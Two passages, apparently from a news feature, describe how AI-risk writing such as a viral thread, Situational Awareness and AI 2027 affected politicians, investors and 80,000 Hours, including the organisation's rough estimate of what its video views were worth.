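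Coxon's thread got politicians to respond. Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had proposed an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders, who caucuses with the Democrats, promised a bill to pause AI development, though according to paddo he was already drafting it. Anthropic's response was more limited. Coxon had written that a solution might require a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities. Four days after the thread, Amodei published his essay on pacing, which explicitly didn't call for a halt to training. It was easier for him to agree with Coxon's warning because he didn't accept the remedy.

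Aaronson worries that people in Washington who want to speed up AI at all costs will use *Situational Awareness* to support their case, even if Aschenbrenner disagrees with them. It is uncertain how much the essays influenced Washington, since many of those people wanted to beat China anyway. The effect on investors is easier to see, because Aschenbrenner's fund attracted a lot of money.

Even 80,000 Hours, which paid to promote *AI 2027*, doesn't know what effect it had. The organisation estimates that an hour spent watching its videos could be worth between a three-hundredth and a third of an hour spent reading its website. On that basis, the 1.4 million hours of viewing are worth between about 4,700 and 467,000 hours of reading. It has no good data on who watched or whether they did anything differently afterwards. When a commenter asked about this, 80,000 Hours called it the biggest question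 its video team still had to answer.
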